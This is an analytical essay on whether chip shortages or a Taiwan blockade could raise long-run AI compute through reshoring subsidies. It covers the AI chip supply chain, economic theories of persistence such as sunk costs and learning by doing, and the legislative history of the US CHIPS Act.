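# Could a chip supply shock speed up AI in the long run? Reshoring and subsidies after shortages and blockades

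## The argument and the terms it uses

A chip supply shock is a sudden fall in the number of chips that buyers can obtain. Shortages, embargoes, blockades and the destruction of factories can all cause one. Artificial intelligence is unusually exposed to such shocks because one manufacturer, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), makes nearly all of the specialized chips that companies use to train and run AI models, mostly in Taiwan. These chips are called AI accelerators, and the best known are Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. During a shock, AI developers have less computing power than they would otherwise have had, and their work slows down. But a short shock might alarm governments enough that they pay for spare chip factories, and those factories might leave the world with more AI hardware in the long run than it would have had without the shock.

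The precedent for the argument is the chip shortage of 2021 and the US CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022. The act provided $39 billion for chip factories and equipment and $11 billion for research. It also created a tax credit for investment in chip factories, worth 25 percent at first and 35 percent since 2025. Its purpose was reshoring, which means moving production back to the country that uses the product, or building it there. The United States had about 37 percent of the world's chip fabrication capacity in 1990 and about 10 percent in 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026). GAO's *Semiconductors* (2026), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, places the program's origin "amid a global semiconductor shortage". That phrase doesn't establish that the shortage caused the program, and how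 much of the law the shortage explains is open to argument.

Amir Najafi, writing for Vision of Humanity, the website of the Institute for Economics and Peace, applies similar reasoning to Taiwan. Najafi argues that if a conflict wrecked the island's factories, the United States, the European Union, South Korea and Japan "could collectively emerge stronger", because they would speed up building efforts that bureaucracy and limited capacity now hold back. Najafi does not estimate how much capacity this would add or when.

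### Six claims

In full, the argument is a chain:

1. A shock cuts the supply of chips, AI accelerators included.
2. Governments respond with money.
3. The money pays for fabs (factories that make chips on silicon wafers) that companies would not otherwise have built.
4. Those fabs add to the world's capacity.
5. The added capacity becomes AI compute, meaning working accelerators in data centers.
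6. It arrives early enough to matter.

The argument needs all six, and each can fail while the others hold. For instance, a shock can hit the chip industry but not AI. In early 2026 the war in Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz to most shipping and cut off the Gulf's helium, about a third of world supply. Fabs use helium to cool wafers. The research group Epoch AI judged in *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) that AI chip production would probably continue, because chipmakers earn enough to outbid other buyers. TSMC spent about $3 billion on electricity in 2024, under 3 percent of its revenue, so even a doubling of power prices would not have stopped it. Later figures fit that judgment. According to Epoch AI's running data page, *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped twice as much TPU computing power in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second.

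Governments may also respond to a shock with measures other than subsidies. According to the Congressional Research Service, President Trump urged Congress in March 2025 to scrap the CHIPS Act and called tariffs the better incentive. Where governments do subsidize fabs, a company may receive the money for a fab it would have built anyway.

A new fab in Arizona may instead mean one fewer in Taiwan. The subsidy would then achieve its official purpose of creating redundant capacity, which is capacity in a second place so that losing the first does not stop supply. But it would not support the argument, because it would move production without adding to the world total.

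Even a fab that adds to the total may make chips for cars or phones. The four leading designers of AI accelerators used only about 11 percent of the world's leading-edge wafers in 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI chip components explorer*. The response lag is the time from a shock to volume production at the fabs built in response. A long enough lag could make the extra hardware irrelevant to the period people care about.

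Someone who gave each claim an 80 percent chance, supposing the earlier ones true, would have to give the whole chain about 26 percent.

### From design to data center

An accelerator begins as a design, and Nvidia dominates this step. By late 2025 its chips supplied over 66 percent of the AI computing power in use worldwide, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. Google, Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei design accelerators too. According to Grunewald and Phenicie's *How AI Chips Are Made*, engineers set out what the chip must do, model its logic, and use design software to turn the model into a physical layout, which takes a year or longer for a cutting-edge chip. They design for one process node, meaning one generation of manufacturing technology, and follow the rules the fab supplies for that node. A customer that lost access to TSMC would therefore have to rework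 its chip before Samsung could make it.

The fab then builds the design on silicon wafers, thin discs usually 300 millimeters across. Machines coat a wafer with a light-sensitive chemical and shine ultraviolet light through a photomask, a plate that works like a stencil. Other machines etch away the material that the pattern leaves uncovered. The cycle repeats for each layer, over hundreds of steps, and contamination or a faulty machine can ruin chips at any step. The yield is the share of chips without defects, and a fab with a poor yield can run at full capacity and still produce few working chips.

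Accelerators need leading-edge nodes, the newest manufacturing processes. In 2024 and 2025 that meant TSMC's 3-to-5-nanometer class, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*. Patterns this fine require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes. Taiwan produces about 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, which compute rather than store data, according to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026). AI also depends on mature nodes, the older processes used for chips in cars and appliances. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) notes that each accelerator is surrounded by many supporting chips that need mature-node capacity, where GlobalFoundries, UMC and SMIC are large producers. A shortage of these cheaper chips could therefore delay the supply of usable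 accelerators.

Memory and processors come from different factories. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory dies (single chips cut from a wafer) that sits beside the processor. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and the American company Micron make nearly all of it. Epoch AI calls HBM the most expensive part of an AI chip and perhaps the tightest limit on production in late 2025.

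Advanced packaging joins the processor and memory dies into one accelerator. TSMC's main version, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), was used to place Nvidia's H100 processor beside six stacks of memory. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, puts the leading firm's share of advanced packaging at close to 90 percent. A fab outside Taiwan that sent its wafers there for packaging would give little protection against a blockade.

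Companies mount finished accelerators in servers and racks and add network switches, ordinary processors, storage, cooling and power supplies. Epoch AI estimates that the four leading designers spent about $53 billion on chip components in 2025, not counting this other equipment. Each accelerator draws around 1,000 watts at full load, so chips without a grid connection sit in warehouses. Epoch AI estimates from customs and production records that about 72 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. The United States thus leads in chip design and use but depends on East Asia for most of the steps in between.

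Akimitsu measures supplier concentration at each step with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squared market shares in percent. A monopoly scores 10,000, and US antitrust agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Cloud computing scores 1,410, HBM 4,174, advanced packaging 8,100 (90 squared) and leading-edge lithography 10,000. Because each input is a small part of the final product's cost, Akimitsu concludes that the danger is losing the input altogether, not paying more for it. That is a good reason to want a second supplier. But the index doesn't measure where suppliers operate, which matters for packaging. If TSMC moved half of its packaging to Arizona, a blockade of Taiwan would do far less harm, even though the score would stay at 8,100.

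### Shortage, blockade and war

Shocks differ in how much chipmaking capacity survives them. In a shortage, every factory keeps running but demand outgrows what they can make, as happened to carmakers in 2021. AI companies already face a similar problem. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, reported in May that a lack of compute was forcing them to choose between tighter usage limits, higher prices and cuts to research. A shortage also makes chips more profitable to produce, which gives manufacturers a reason to expand with or without a subsidy. This makes it harder to credit governments with the fabs that follow.

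A blockade stops shipments but leaves the factories intact. They may still fall idle, because a navy that stopped chip exports could also stop fuel imports. Taiwan gets roughly 30 to 40 percent of its electricity from gas, which it has to import by sea in liquid form, as Epoch AI notes in its analysis of the Iran war. Once shipping resumed, however, the same engineers could restart the machines.

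A war can destroy Taiwan's chipmaking machines and scatter its engineers. The essay *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* predicts that in a shooting war, one side or the other would wreck much of Taiwan's chip manufacturing. It adds that a good part of TSMC's lead reportedly depends on its engineers and on what a small number of individuals know. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) says Taiwan's own government might sabotage the fabs. It also says that the risk of war alone, even without fighting or a blockade, could slow the industry by making investment in Taiwan look unwise.

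The argument for a long-run gain concerns shortages and blockades. It is much weaker for a war, which would take away people and suppliers best able to set up replacement fabs. Even in peacetime, TSMC delayed its first Arizona fab in July 2023 because it lacked workers who could install the equipment, and it planned to bring some from Taiwan, the Congressional Research Service reports. Najafi's optimistic passage is about ruined fabs, but it is conditional on countries managing to "overcome talent shortages and establish end-to-end supply chains", which is hardest to do in a war.

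The cases also differ in cost. The institute behind Vision of Humanity estimates that a blockade would cost the world economy $2.7 trillion and a full-scale conflict $10 trillion. In its first year, a blockade would shrink world output by 2.8 percent and Taiwan's by nearly 40 percent. Governments would then have less tax revenue for subsidizing fabs, but a stronger motive to do so.

A blockade could escalate or end in a bargain. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* describes a possible settlement in which the United States loosens its export controls or gives China access to TSMC's or ASML's technology. Such a deal would change who gets AI compute, and by restoring supply it might also remove the urgency to build chip plants elsewhere.

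### Higher than what?

In this argument, "more hardware than before" has to mean more than on the baseline path, the course that AI compute capacity would have taken without the shock. Exceeding the level on the day the shock began is an easier test, because capacity is growing so fast that it soon passes that level anyway.

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, doubling every nine months. If a shock halved those sales and growth then resumed at the old pace, sales would return to their pre-shock level in nine months but would remain at half of what they would have been without the shock. To close that gap, sales would have to grow faster than 2.5-fold a year for a time. If a blockade ended with the fabs undamaged, sales could rebound quickly, but any expansion the blockade had delayed would still be missing.

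Nobody can observe the baseline after a shock, so it has to be forecast, and the forecast is uncertain. Growth was roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. A slower baseline would be easier to exceed. The baseline also depends on what is measured. Epoch AI estimates that in one recent year the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while raw compute grew 2.6-fold.

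"AI compute capacity" can mean the computing power of all installed accelerators or the rate at which companies add to it. The rate recovers first. If new fabs lift it above the baseline in the sixth year after a shock, the world is still short of the chips it didn't make in the first five. The break-even date is when total AI compute produced since the shock began catches up with the baseline path. Chips do become less important as they age. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a leading chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it. The missing chips would eventually have left frontier training anyway, so the loss matters less in the distant future, but not in the years before then.

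The baseline also includes what governments and companies have already begun or committed to. TSMC plans six fabs in Arizona and operates one, according to the Stimson Center, and in January 2026 Taiwanese companies committed to invest $250 billion in US chip and AI-related industries. An estimate of how many American fabs a future blockade would add would have to exclude those that these plans would produce anyway.

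## Economic theory: how a temporary shock can have lasting effects

Chip prices rise during a shortage and fall when supply returns. If chipmakers always matched their capacity to the current price, they would close the extra fabs when the shortage ended, and AI compute capacity would drift back to its baseline path. The simplest reason capacity might stay higher is that a fab costs a great deal to build and much less to keep running.

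### Sunk costs

A new fab costs on the order of $20 billion, according to Bown and Wang (2024). Most of that is a sunk cost, meaning the owner can't recover it by closing the fab. Chip prices that are too low to justify building a fab can therefore be high enough to keep an existing one open.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a $20 billion fab produces 500,000 wafers a year for ten years, and that labor, materials and power cost $6,000 per wafer. To recover the $20 billion with a 10 percent annual return, the owner needs another $3.25 billion a year, or about $6,500 per wafer, for a full cost of about $12,500. If wafers normally sell for $10,000, nobody builds this fab. But once it exists, the owner keeps it open, because each wafer sells for $4,000 more than it costs to make, which adds up to $2 billion a year above running costs.

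At the normal price, those earnings don't cover the cost of construction. Ten years of them are worth $12.3 billion on the day the fab opens, $7.7 billion less than it cost to build. If a shortage held the price at $16,000 for the first two years of production, the extra income would be worth $5.2 billion, which wouldn't close the gap. A short shortage would probably end before the fab opened, so a government has to cover most or all of the gap. The 35 percent US tax credit would cover $7 billion of it. After that, the fab can operate without further subsidy as long as the price stays above $6,000.

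The formal version of this idea comes from the study of exchange rates. The dollar rose steeply between 1980 and 1985, which made it profitable for foreign firms to enter the American market, and many American businesspeople feared that these firms would stay after the dollar fell. Baldwin and Krugman (1986), in *Persistent Trade Effects of Large Exchange Rate Shocks*, showed how that could happen. In their model a foreign firm decides in each period whether to sell in the United States. Its operating profit, Y(E), rises with the value of the dollar, E. Entering the market costs N, and staying in it costs a smaller amount, M. The expected future profits of a firm are V₁ if it is already in the market and V₀ if it is outside, and the firm discounts them by a factor δ. It enters when the dollar rises above E₁ and leaves when the dollar falls below E₀. At each threshold, being in and being out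 are worth the same:

Y(E₁) − N + δV₁ = δV₀

Y(E₀) − M + δV₁ = δV₀

Subtracting the second line from the first gives Y(E₁) − Y(E₀) = N − M. Because N is larger than M, attracting the firm takes a stronger dollar than keeping it. Between the two thresholds, the firm is present only if it had already entered. A small rise in the dollar has no effect, but a rise past E₁ brings the firm in, and it stays when the dollar returns to its starting level. Baldwin and Krugman found that this pattern doesn't average out across many industries with different thresholds. For chips, the price of a wafer plus any subsidy takes the place of the dollar.

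Avinash Dixit's 1989 article on entry and exit decisions adds that uncertainty widens the gap between the thresholds. If prices change unpredictably, a company waits for a price well above full cost before it builds, because the price might soon fall. It also stays open when the price drops somewhat below running cost, because the price might recover.

*Deindustrialization, Reindustrialization, and the Real Exchange Rate* (1988) models an economy in which moving resources between sectors is costly. When people expect a capital inflow to be temporary, fewer resources move and the exchange rate swings further. Chipmakers who expect a shortage to pass have the same reason to raise prices rather than build new capacity. This complicates the argument that a short shock could speed up AI, because the shocks that would harm AI least are also the least likely to draw private investment, so new capacity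 would depend more on governments.

*Sunk-Cost Hysteresis* (1989) extends the theory to firms that forecast correctly. The range of conditions in which no firm enters or leaves still tends to widen as sunk costs grow, but well-entrenched firms become more likely to exit when shocks last longer. A fab's owner might keep it open through a slump they expect to end but close it if the slump looks permanent.

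This argument is harder to apply to AI because accelerators need the newest processes. To keep making them, a fab has to buy new equipment every few years, and that money isn't sunk until the owner spends it. In Baldwin and Krugman's terms, the cost of staying in the market (M) is then close to the cost of entering it (N), which leaves little sunk cost to make the effects of a temporary shock last. Sunk costs could keep a fab built in a crisis running for decades making chips for cars, but that would do little for AI.

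Production that persists in one place does not necessarily add to total capacity. Baldwin and Krugman's model concerns who supplies a market. When they let trade affect the exchange rate, the entry of foreign firms left the dollar persistently lower, enough to balance trade but not enough to win back the lost markets. For chips, the price of wafers plays the role of the exchange rate. If the subsidized fab's 500,000 wafers a year lower the price that other chipmakers expect, one of them may cancel a fab in Taiwan. Sunk costs make it plausible that production would stay in Arizona after a shock, but they give much weaker support to the claim that world production would rise. Baldwin and Krugman also left open how large such effects are in practice.

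### Learning by doing

Chipmakers improve with practice, mostly by reducing the share of chips that are defective. That share can be as high as 90 percent early in a chip's production and fall below 10 percent with experience. In *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, Irwin and Klenow (1994) measured this learning for DRAM, the standard working memory of computers, using quarterly shipments of seven generations of chips from 1974 to 1992. Each doubling of a firm's accumulated experience cut its unit costs by about 20 percent. A firm learned about three times as much from making a chip itself as from another firm making one, and it learned as much from foreign rivals as from domestic ones.

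These estimates allow a rough calculation of how far behind a newcomer starts. If an established firm has made 900 million chips of one generation, and each chip a rival makes adds a third as much experience as one of a firm's own, a newcomer that has made none begins with the equivalent of 300 million. The leader has three times as much experience, or about 1.6 doublings, so the newcomer's costs are about 42 percent higher. If a blockade then stops the leader while the newcomer makes 300 million chips, the gap shrinks to about 18 percent, and the newcomer may survive when the leader returns. Réka Juhász found this kind of effect in French cotton spinning after the Napoleonic blockade.

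The argument for lasting effects is weakest where it assumes that experience with one generation of chips helps firms make the next. Irwin and Klenow found that such experience helped noticeably in only two of seven cases. Seven firms began making the 64K generation of chips without having made its predecessor, while five older producers dropped out. Since each generation lasted only three to five years, Irwin and Klenow concluded that any gains from promoting the industry might be short-lived.

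Gruber (1998), in *Learning by Doing and Spillovers*, studied EPROMs, memory chips that keep their contents without power. Gruber agreed with Irwin and Klenow that firms learn mainly from their own output, and about as much from foreign rivals as from domestic ones, but found that learning carried over widely between chip generations. If that holds for AI processors, a temporary push could help a chipmaker for much longer than Irwin and Klenow's results suggest. Neither study settles whether it does, because both cover memory chips from several decades ago. A company like TSMC makes many customers' designs on the same process, so what its engineers learn from one chip may apply to others at once.

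Firms may also learn less from output alone than the 20 percent figure implies. According to *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (1998), costs fall because engineers deliberately work on yields, and some of what they learn applies only to the plant where they developed the process. A government that pays for wafers without attracting experienced engineers would then get less learning for its money. Knowledge is easier to share within one company. Irwin and Klenow cite IBM engineers who regularly compared yields at plants in Germany and Vermont and raised both. Such sharing may help explain the early progress of TSMC's Arizona fab. Goldberg (2024) notes that skeptics expected the need to learn by experience to hold the fab back, yet in September 2024 it was reportedly on track to meet its 2025 production targets. The fab's progress is a less encouraging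 precedent for a subsidized newcomer, which would have no established fabs of its own to learn from.

International learning weakens the national case for subsidies but strengthens the global one. Irwin and Klenow note that a country subsidizing its own chipmakers is partly paying for a benefit to everyone, which they consider a poor reason to favor domestic firms. For the world's supply of AI compute, however, this spillover is an advantage, since a subsidy in Ohio could lower costs in South Korea. In *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2024) similarly argue that subsidies can have positive global effects in an industry where knowledge crosses borders, despite fears of a wasteful subsidy race.

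Knowledge doesn't cross borders automatically, though. In the 2026 version of their paper, Goldberg and colleagues attribute the spillovers to technology transfers, input suppliers, and companies that design chips but have other firms make them. The companies involved can withhold what they know, and a government alarmed by a blockade might order them to. The shock also reduces learning directly, because when Taiwan's fabs make fewer chips, they and others learn less from production.

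### Too little insurance

A shock could also have lasting effects by correcting underinvestment in second suppliers. A company that keeps a second supplier pays the whole cost but shares the benefit with its customers. Suppose a company spends $10 billion a year on Taiwanese chips and could buy half of them in the United States for 25 percent more. That would cost an extra $1.25 billion a year. Suppose also that a blockade would cost the company $50 billion in profits, that the American chips would save half of that, and that the chance of a blockade is 3 percent a year. The protection is then worth only $750 million a year to the company, so it keeps buying all its chips from Taiwan. But if the American chips would also save its customers $25 billion in a blockade, the protection is worth $1.5 billion a year to the company and its customers combined, which is more than it costs. A subsidy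 could cover the $500 million a year between the cost and what the protection is worth to the company.

This reasoning is sound but leaves out the company's competitors. In *Supply Chain Resilience*, Grossman, Helpman and Lhuillier (2023) model companies that each buy one critical input at home, abroad, or both. Foreign suppliers are cheaper but riskier than home suppliers. Each supplier relationship carries a fixed cost, and a disruption can hit one supplier or a whole country. In the model, two opposing effects distort how much companies value a backup supplier. They ignore part of what consumers gain from it, which makes them value it too little. But some of the profit they expect to make in a crisis would come from sales that surviving rivals would otherwise have made, which makes them value it too much, because that profit moves money between companies without making society richer.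 Companies also charge more than their products cost to make, so people buy too few of them even in normal times.

Which of these effects dominates depends on how buyers respond to prices. In the standard case, where the ease of substituting one product for another is the same at every price, the effects on consumers and on rivals cancel out, leaving only the markup. The best practical policy is then a subsidy for having suppliers in both countries, with no preference for home or abroad. If buyers become more sensitive to price as prices rise, as they do for many consumer goods, companies may invest too much in second suppliers, and taxing those suppliers can be the right policy. In simulations with two otherwise identical countries, Grossman and colleagues found that the government should tax second suppliers when overall demand responded weakly to price and subsidize them when it responded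 more strongly.

The model's results on reshoring are less intuitive. If the foreign country becomes riskier but costs are the same in both countries, companies move home on their own. Few suppliers then remain abroad to serve consumers if disaster strikes at home, so the best policy shifts toward supporting foreign suppliers. If the two countries are equally risky but the foreign one is much cheaper, the best policy may favor domestic suppliers. Taiwan is both cheaper than the United States and more exposed to attack, and the model gives no general answer for that combination. In the standard case, a second source in Japan would deserve as much support as one in Arizona.

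The model leaves out national security and the effects of a wider recession, both of which strengthen the case for subsidies. Earlier research on embargoes supports subsidies more directly. Grossman and colleagues cite a 1977 paper by Wolfgang Mayer, who showed that subsidizing domestic production is the best response to a threatened cut-off when adjusting production afterward is costly. Fabs fit that condition well because they take years to build.

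Mickle's February 2026 New York Times investigation, *The looming Taiwan chip disaster that Silicon Valley has long ignored*, describes repeated efforts to persuade chip buyers to insure against losing Taiwan's supply, with little apparent success. In the fall of 2021 the White House gave semiconductor executives a classified briefing on the danger of a blockade or invasion, but they were skeptical. A confidential industry report commissioned in 2022 estimated that losing Taiwan's chips would cut US economic output by 11 percent. In July 2023 the heads of the CIA and of US national intelligence told the chief executives of Apple, Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm that China might move on Taiwan in 2027. Apple's Tim Cook said afterward that he slept "with one eye open". Even so, six people close to the industry told Mickle that the companies placed no significant new orders for American chips.

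The companies had ordinary commercial reasons not to buy more American-made chips, which cost over 25 percent more and, in TSMC's case, were a generation behind those it made in Taiwan. Apple, Nvidia and others had already promised to buy enough to justify three TSMC fabs in Arizona, so they were partly insured. But Bill Wiseman of the consulting firm McKinsey said executives also reason that if they are in trouble, "everyone else is screwed" too. This conflicts with the idea that companies overinsure to profit from their rivals' misfortune. A company with American chips during a blockade would have had the market nearly to itself, but few seem to have thought that was worth paying for.

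The episode supports the claim that buyers underinsure. It gives less support to the claim that a shock would lead them to insure more, since they did not move their orders after the 2021 shortage, Russia's invasion of Ukraine or two classified briefings. They did respond to pressure. Mickle reports that President Trump's threat of tariffs led Nvidia to agree to buy more chips from Arizona, after which TSMC promised another $100 billion of US investment. A blockade would be far more persuasive than a briefing, but a buyer might respond by splitting the same order between Taiwan and Arizona, which would relocate production without increasing it.

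### Gluts, duplicate plants and fading support

Fabs take years to build, so those ordered during a shortage open after market conditions have changed. Each chipmaker sees the same high price and plans to fill the same shortfall. Suppose demand exceeds supply by the output of four fabs and eight companies each order one. When all eight open, the price collapses, and companies stop building until demand catches up. Governments can make this worse by subsidizing fabs at the same time, as the United States, Taiwan and China are doing.

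A glut hurts chipmakers but helps chip buyers while it lasts. If the surplus fabs could make AI accelerators, developers would get cheap computing power, and capacity might well exceed its baseline path. But low prices discourage companies from building the next round of fabs, so capacity could later fall below the baseline. Over a full cycle, the shock might change the timing of investment more than its amount.

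The memory of a shock can also discourage investment. Caballero and Pindyck's *Uncertainty, Investment, and Industry Evolution* (1996) studies competitive industries in which companies can't undo their investments. Existing companies gain little when conditions improve for the whole industry, because new entrants hold down the price, but they bear the full loss when conditions worsen, because nobody can take capacity back out. Investors therefore require a higher return when uncertainty rises. The paper estimates from US manufacturing data that doubling industry-wide uncertainty raises the required return by about 20 percent. In the example of the $20 billion fab, that would mean 12 percent instead of 10, and the subsidy needed would rise from $7.7 billion to $8.7 billion.

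Duplicate plants are also less efficient. If the example fab ran half full because a twin elsewhere took the other half of its orders, its construction cost per wafer would double to about $13,000. Splitting production also slows learning. By Irwin and Klenow's estimates, if two firms divide a given output equally, each gains two-thirds of the experience a single firm would have had, and costs are about 14 percent higher. The loss would be smaller if one company ran both plants and shared what it learned. Higher costs mean that the same spending buys fewer accelerators, so there is reason to expect a more secure chip industry to be somewhat smaller.

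Finally, voters and politicians may lose interest once chips are plentiful again. The evidence for this is thin, since even Trump, who wanted to scrap the CHIPS Act, kept its goal of reshoring. Fading support would have little effect on existing fabs, because their construction costs are already sunk, but a large effect on planned ones. A chipmaker that expects the subsidies to end with the emergency has good reason to finish the fab it has started but not plan another.

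## The legislative record: did the shortage produce the CHIPS Act?

Congress passed the CHIPS Act in July 2022, after carmakers and many other manufacturers had been short of chips for more than a year. If the shortage produced the law, it is good evidence that a chip supply shock can lead a government to pay for fabs. But senators had drafted the plan, and Congress had authorized it, before the worst of the shortage.

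### A shortage of cheap chips

In early 2020 many companies cut their chip orders because they expected the pandemic to cause a slump. Instead, according to Rinehart and Kirchhoff's *The Political Economy of the CHIPS and Science Act*, people stuck at home with stimulus checks bought computers, televisions and kitchen appliances, and later cars. TSMC had responded to weak demand by retiring equipment for an old 250-nanometer process, so some of the carmakers' suppliers had to redesign their chips for a newer one. In February 2021 a winter storm shut down fabs in Texas, and a month later a fire at a Renesas plant in Japan stopped its production of car chips for three months.

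Chipmakers had little slack to make up the difference. Fabs ran at over 90 percent of capacity from the second quarter of 2020 through 2021, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information* (2022), a survey with more than 150 responses from chipmakers and their customers. Median demand for the chips that buyers named was as much as 17 percent higher in 2021 than in 2019. The median stock of the hardest chips to get fell from 40 days' supply to less than five. A car plant with five days of chips has to stop if an overseas supplier closes for two weeks. Adding capacity was slow partly because the makers of chipmaking equipment couldn't get enough chips either, as IHS Markit (2021) pointed out.

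The worst shortages were of chips made on older processes. The Commerce Department's list of the most acute shortages included microcontrollers made on processes of 40 to 250 nanometers, analog chips of 40 to 800 nanometers, and optoelectronic chips, used in sensors and switches, of 65 to 180 nanometers. AI accelerators of the time used processes of about 7 nanometers. Graphics chips were scarce too, partly because cryptocurrency miners wanted them, but the list included no chips close to the leading edge.

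Cars are the best-documented loss. S&P Global Mobility (2023) estimates that the shortage reduced world production by more than 9.5 million cars and other light vehicles in 2021, with the largest loss, 3.5 million, in the third quarter. The firm's figures, as reported by Carscoops (2023), show another 3 million lost in 2022 and about 524,000 in the first half of 2023, for a total of about 13 million. Rinehart and Kirchhoff cite a higher estimate of nearly 20 million for 2021 to 2023, but it counts cars that companies cut from their production schedules, some of which they can build later. WardsAuto's *Bill Boosting U.S. Microchip Production Nears Final Approval* gives an industry figure of 1.5 million vehicles lost in the United States in 2021.

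A lower figure for 2021, 7.7 million vehicles, circulated in Washington. The consulting firm AlixPartners published it as a forecast in September 2021, in *Shortages related to semiconductors to cost the auto industry $210 billion*. The Commerce Department later presented it to Congress as the actual result.

The cost to the whole economy is less certain. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Analysis for CHIPS Act and BIA Briefing*, prepared for members of Congress in 2022, put the loss at $240 billion of US GDP in 2021 but gave no source. It also cited an AlixPartners projection that the shortage took a full percentage point off growth that year. One percent of a $23 trillion economy is $230 billion, so these may be the same estimate in two forms. The department was asking for money when it presented both figures, and neither is a measurement made after the fact.

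Chipmakers responded to the shortage before the government did. The Semiconductor Industry Association expected them to invest close to $150 billion in 2021 and more in 2022. Before 2021, they had never invested more than $115 billion in a year. Companies made some of these investments because they expected subsidies, but high prices and full order books were enough to justify much of the spending.

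### From plan to money

American officials worried about China's chip industry well before the pandemic. In January 2017 President Obama's council of science advisers warned that Chinese industrial policy threatened American chipmaking and national security. Senator John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, co-wrote the first CHIPS bill. In a speech his office published as *Cornyn Hails CHIPS Successes, Texas Semiconductor Boom* (2026), he said that before COVID two members of Trump's cabinet, Mike Pompeo and Wilbur Ross, had raised the problem and asked Congress to act. This is a politician's recollection from six years later, though the events of 2020 are consistent with it.

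On May 15, 2020, TSMC (2020) announced that it intended to build a fab in Arizona. It planned to spend $12 billion between 2021 and 2029 and to make 20,000 wafers a month on its 5-nanometer process, starting in 2024. The company referred to a "mutual understanding and commitment to support" from the federal government and Arizona, and called American investment policy crucial to the project. TSMC was therefore counting on public help before there was a significant chip shortage or a bill to provide that help.

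Cornyn and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the CHIPS for America Act on June 10, 2020. According to the Office of Senator John Cornyn, it offered a 40 percent tax credit for investment in chip factories through 2024, which would shrink and then end by 2027. It also offered $10 billion to match incentives from states and cities. Research programs would have received about $15 billion more, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP).

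On July 21 the Senate voted 96 to 4 to add a version of the plan to the annual defense bill, according to Senate Democrats' *Wrap Up for Tuesday, July 21, 2020* (2020). The amendment provided no money, so the near-unanimous vote is less impressive than it looks. Congress passed the defense act for fiscal 2021 in December, and it became law on January 1, 2021, over a veto by President Trump that was unrelated to chips. The act allowed the Commerce Department to subsidize fabs but didn't fund the subsidies.

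Carmakers began closing assembly lines that winter. On June 8, 2021, the Senate voted 68 to 32 for the US Innovation and Competition Act, which included $52 billion for chips. The worst quarter for car production started three weeks later, but the bill made no progress for months. The House passed its own version in February 2022, and the two chambers could not agree on a common text.

The final push in the summer of 2022 had more to do with bargaining in Congress than with the supply of chips. Rinehart and Kirchhoff recount that Republican leader Mitch McConnell threatened to block the bill while Democrats pursued a separate spending package. Micron and other chipmakers threatened to drop their American expansion plans if Congress didn't act by August. The spending package then seemed to collapse, which removed McConnell's objection, and the Senate passed a narrower bill on July 27. The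 vote was 64 to 33, according to WHRO's *Senate passes bill to reduce reliance on China for semiconductors* (2022). Hours later, Democrats revealed that they had revived the package. House Republican leaders turned against the chip bill, but 24 of their members voted for it, and it passed 243 to 187. President Biden signed it on August 9.

The CHIPS Act did not end the shortage. According to S&P Global Mobility, the shortage was mostly over for carmakers by July 2023. The Commerce Department announced its first final award under the act fourteen months later, in September 2024.

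### Cause, accelerator or justification

The dates show that the chip shortage did not give Congress the idea, and the reasons senators offered in July 2020 also suggest this. In the Congressional Record (2020), Tom Cotton of Arkansas argued that almost three-quarters of the world's chipmaking capacity lay in East Asia, within range of Chinese missiles. Jack Reed of Rhode Island warned that China could cripple Western economies by stopping the flow of chips. Cornyn talked about a shortage of masks, gloves and ventilators, which hospitals had run low on because they depended on Chinese factories. He called this a wake-up call about supply chains and named the lack of domestic chipmaking as one of their biggest weaknesses. So a supply shock did help start the program, but it was a shock to medical supplies.

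The best evidence that the shortage mattered is the funding. Congress authorizes many programs that it never funds, and it had not funded this one before the shortage. Still, the sponsors had intended to seek the money all along. In 2020, Cotton regretted that the Senate had put off the question of funding and looked forward to winning that debate. When the Senate approved the money in June 2021, Senator John Cornyn's office released excerpts from his speech that are almost entirely about China, along with a reminder that it was time to "fund what we authorized".

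The shortage did not clearly make the plan more generous either. Grants for factories grew from $10 billion in the first bill to $39 billion in the law, but the tax credit fell from 40 percent to 25 percent. A company that spent $20 billion on a fab before the end of 2024 would have received $8 billion from the original credit and $5 billion from the later one.

The shortage could help the bill gain supporters. Todd Young of Indiana, one of the bill's Republican authors, spent most of his closing speech on China, but also told the Senate that General Motors had idled its Fort Wayne plant twice that year for lack of chips (Congressional Record, *CHIPS Act of 2022*, 2022). Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, promised cheaper cars and washing machines. Even Bernie Sanders, who opposed the bill as a "blank check" for a profitable industry, accepted that the shortage was real and that the country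 should make more chips. The carmaker Stellantis and a parts manufacturers' association gave the shortage of mature chips as their reason for endorsing the law, in statements collected in the Office of Senator Peters' *Senate Passes CHIPS and Science Act to Lower Costs, Bring Jobs Home*.

These additions may have been decisive. The bill needed 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate and got 64. If idle car plants in their states turned five of those senators from no to yes, the bill would have failed that week without the shortage. Nobody can say whether there were five, because legislators list every reason that might persuade someone without saying which one persuaded them. The delay in 2021 counts against a strong effect. If empty car lots had put irresistible pressure on Congress, it should have acted that autumn instead of the following summer.

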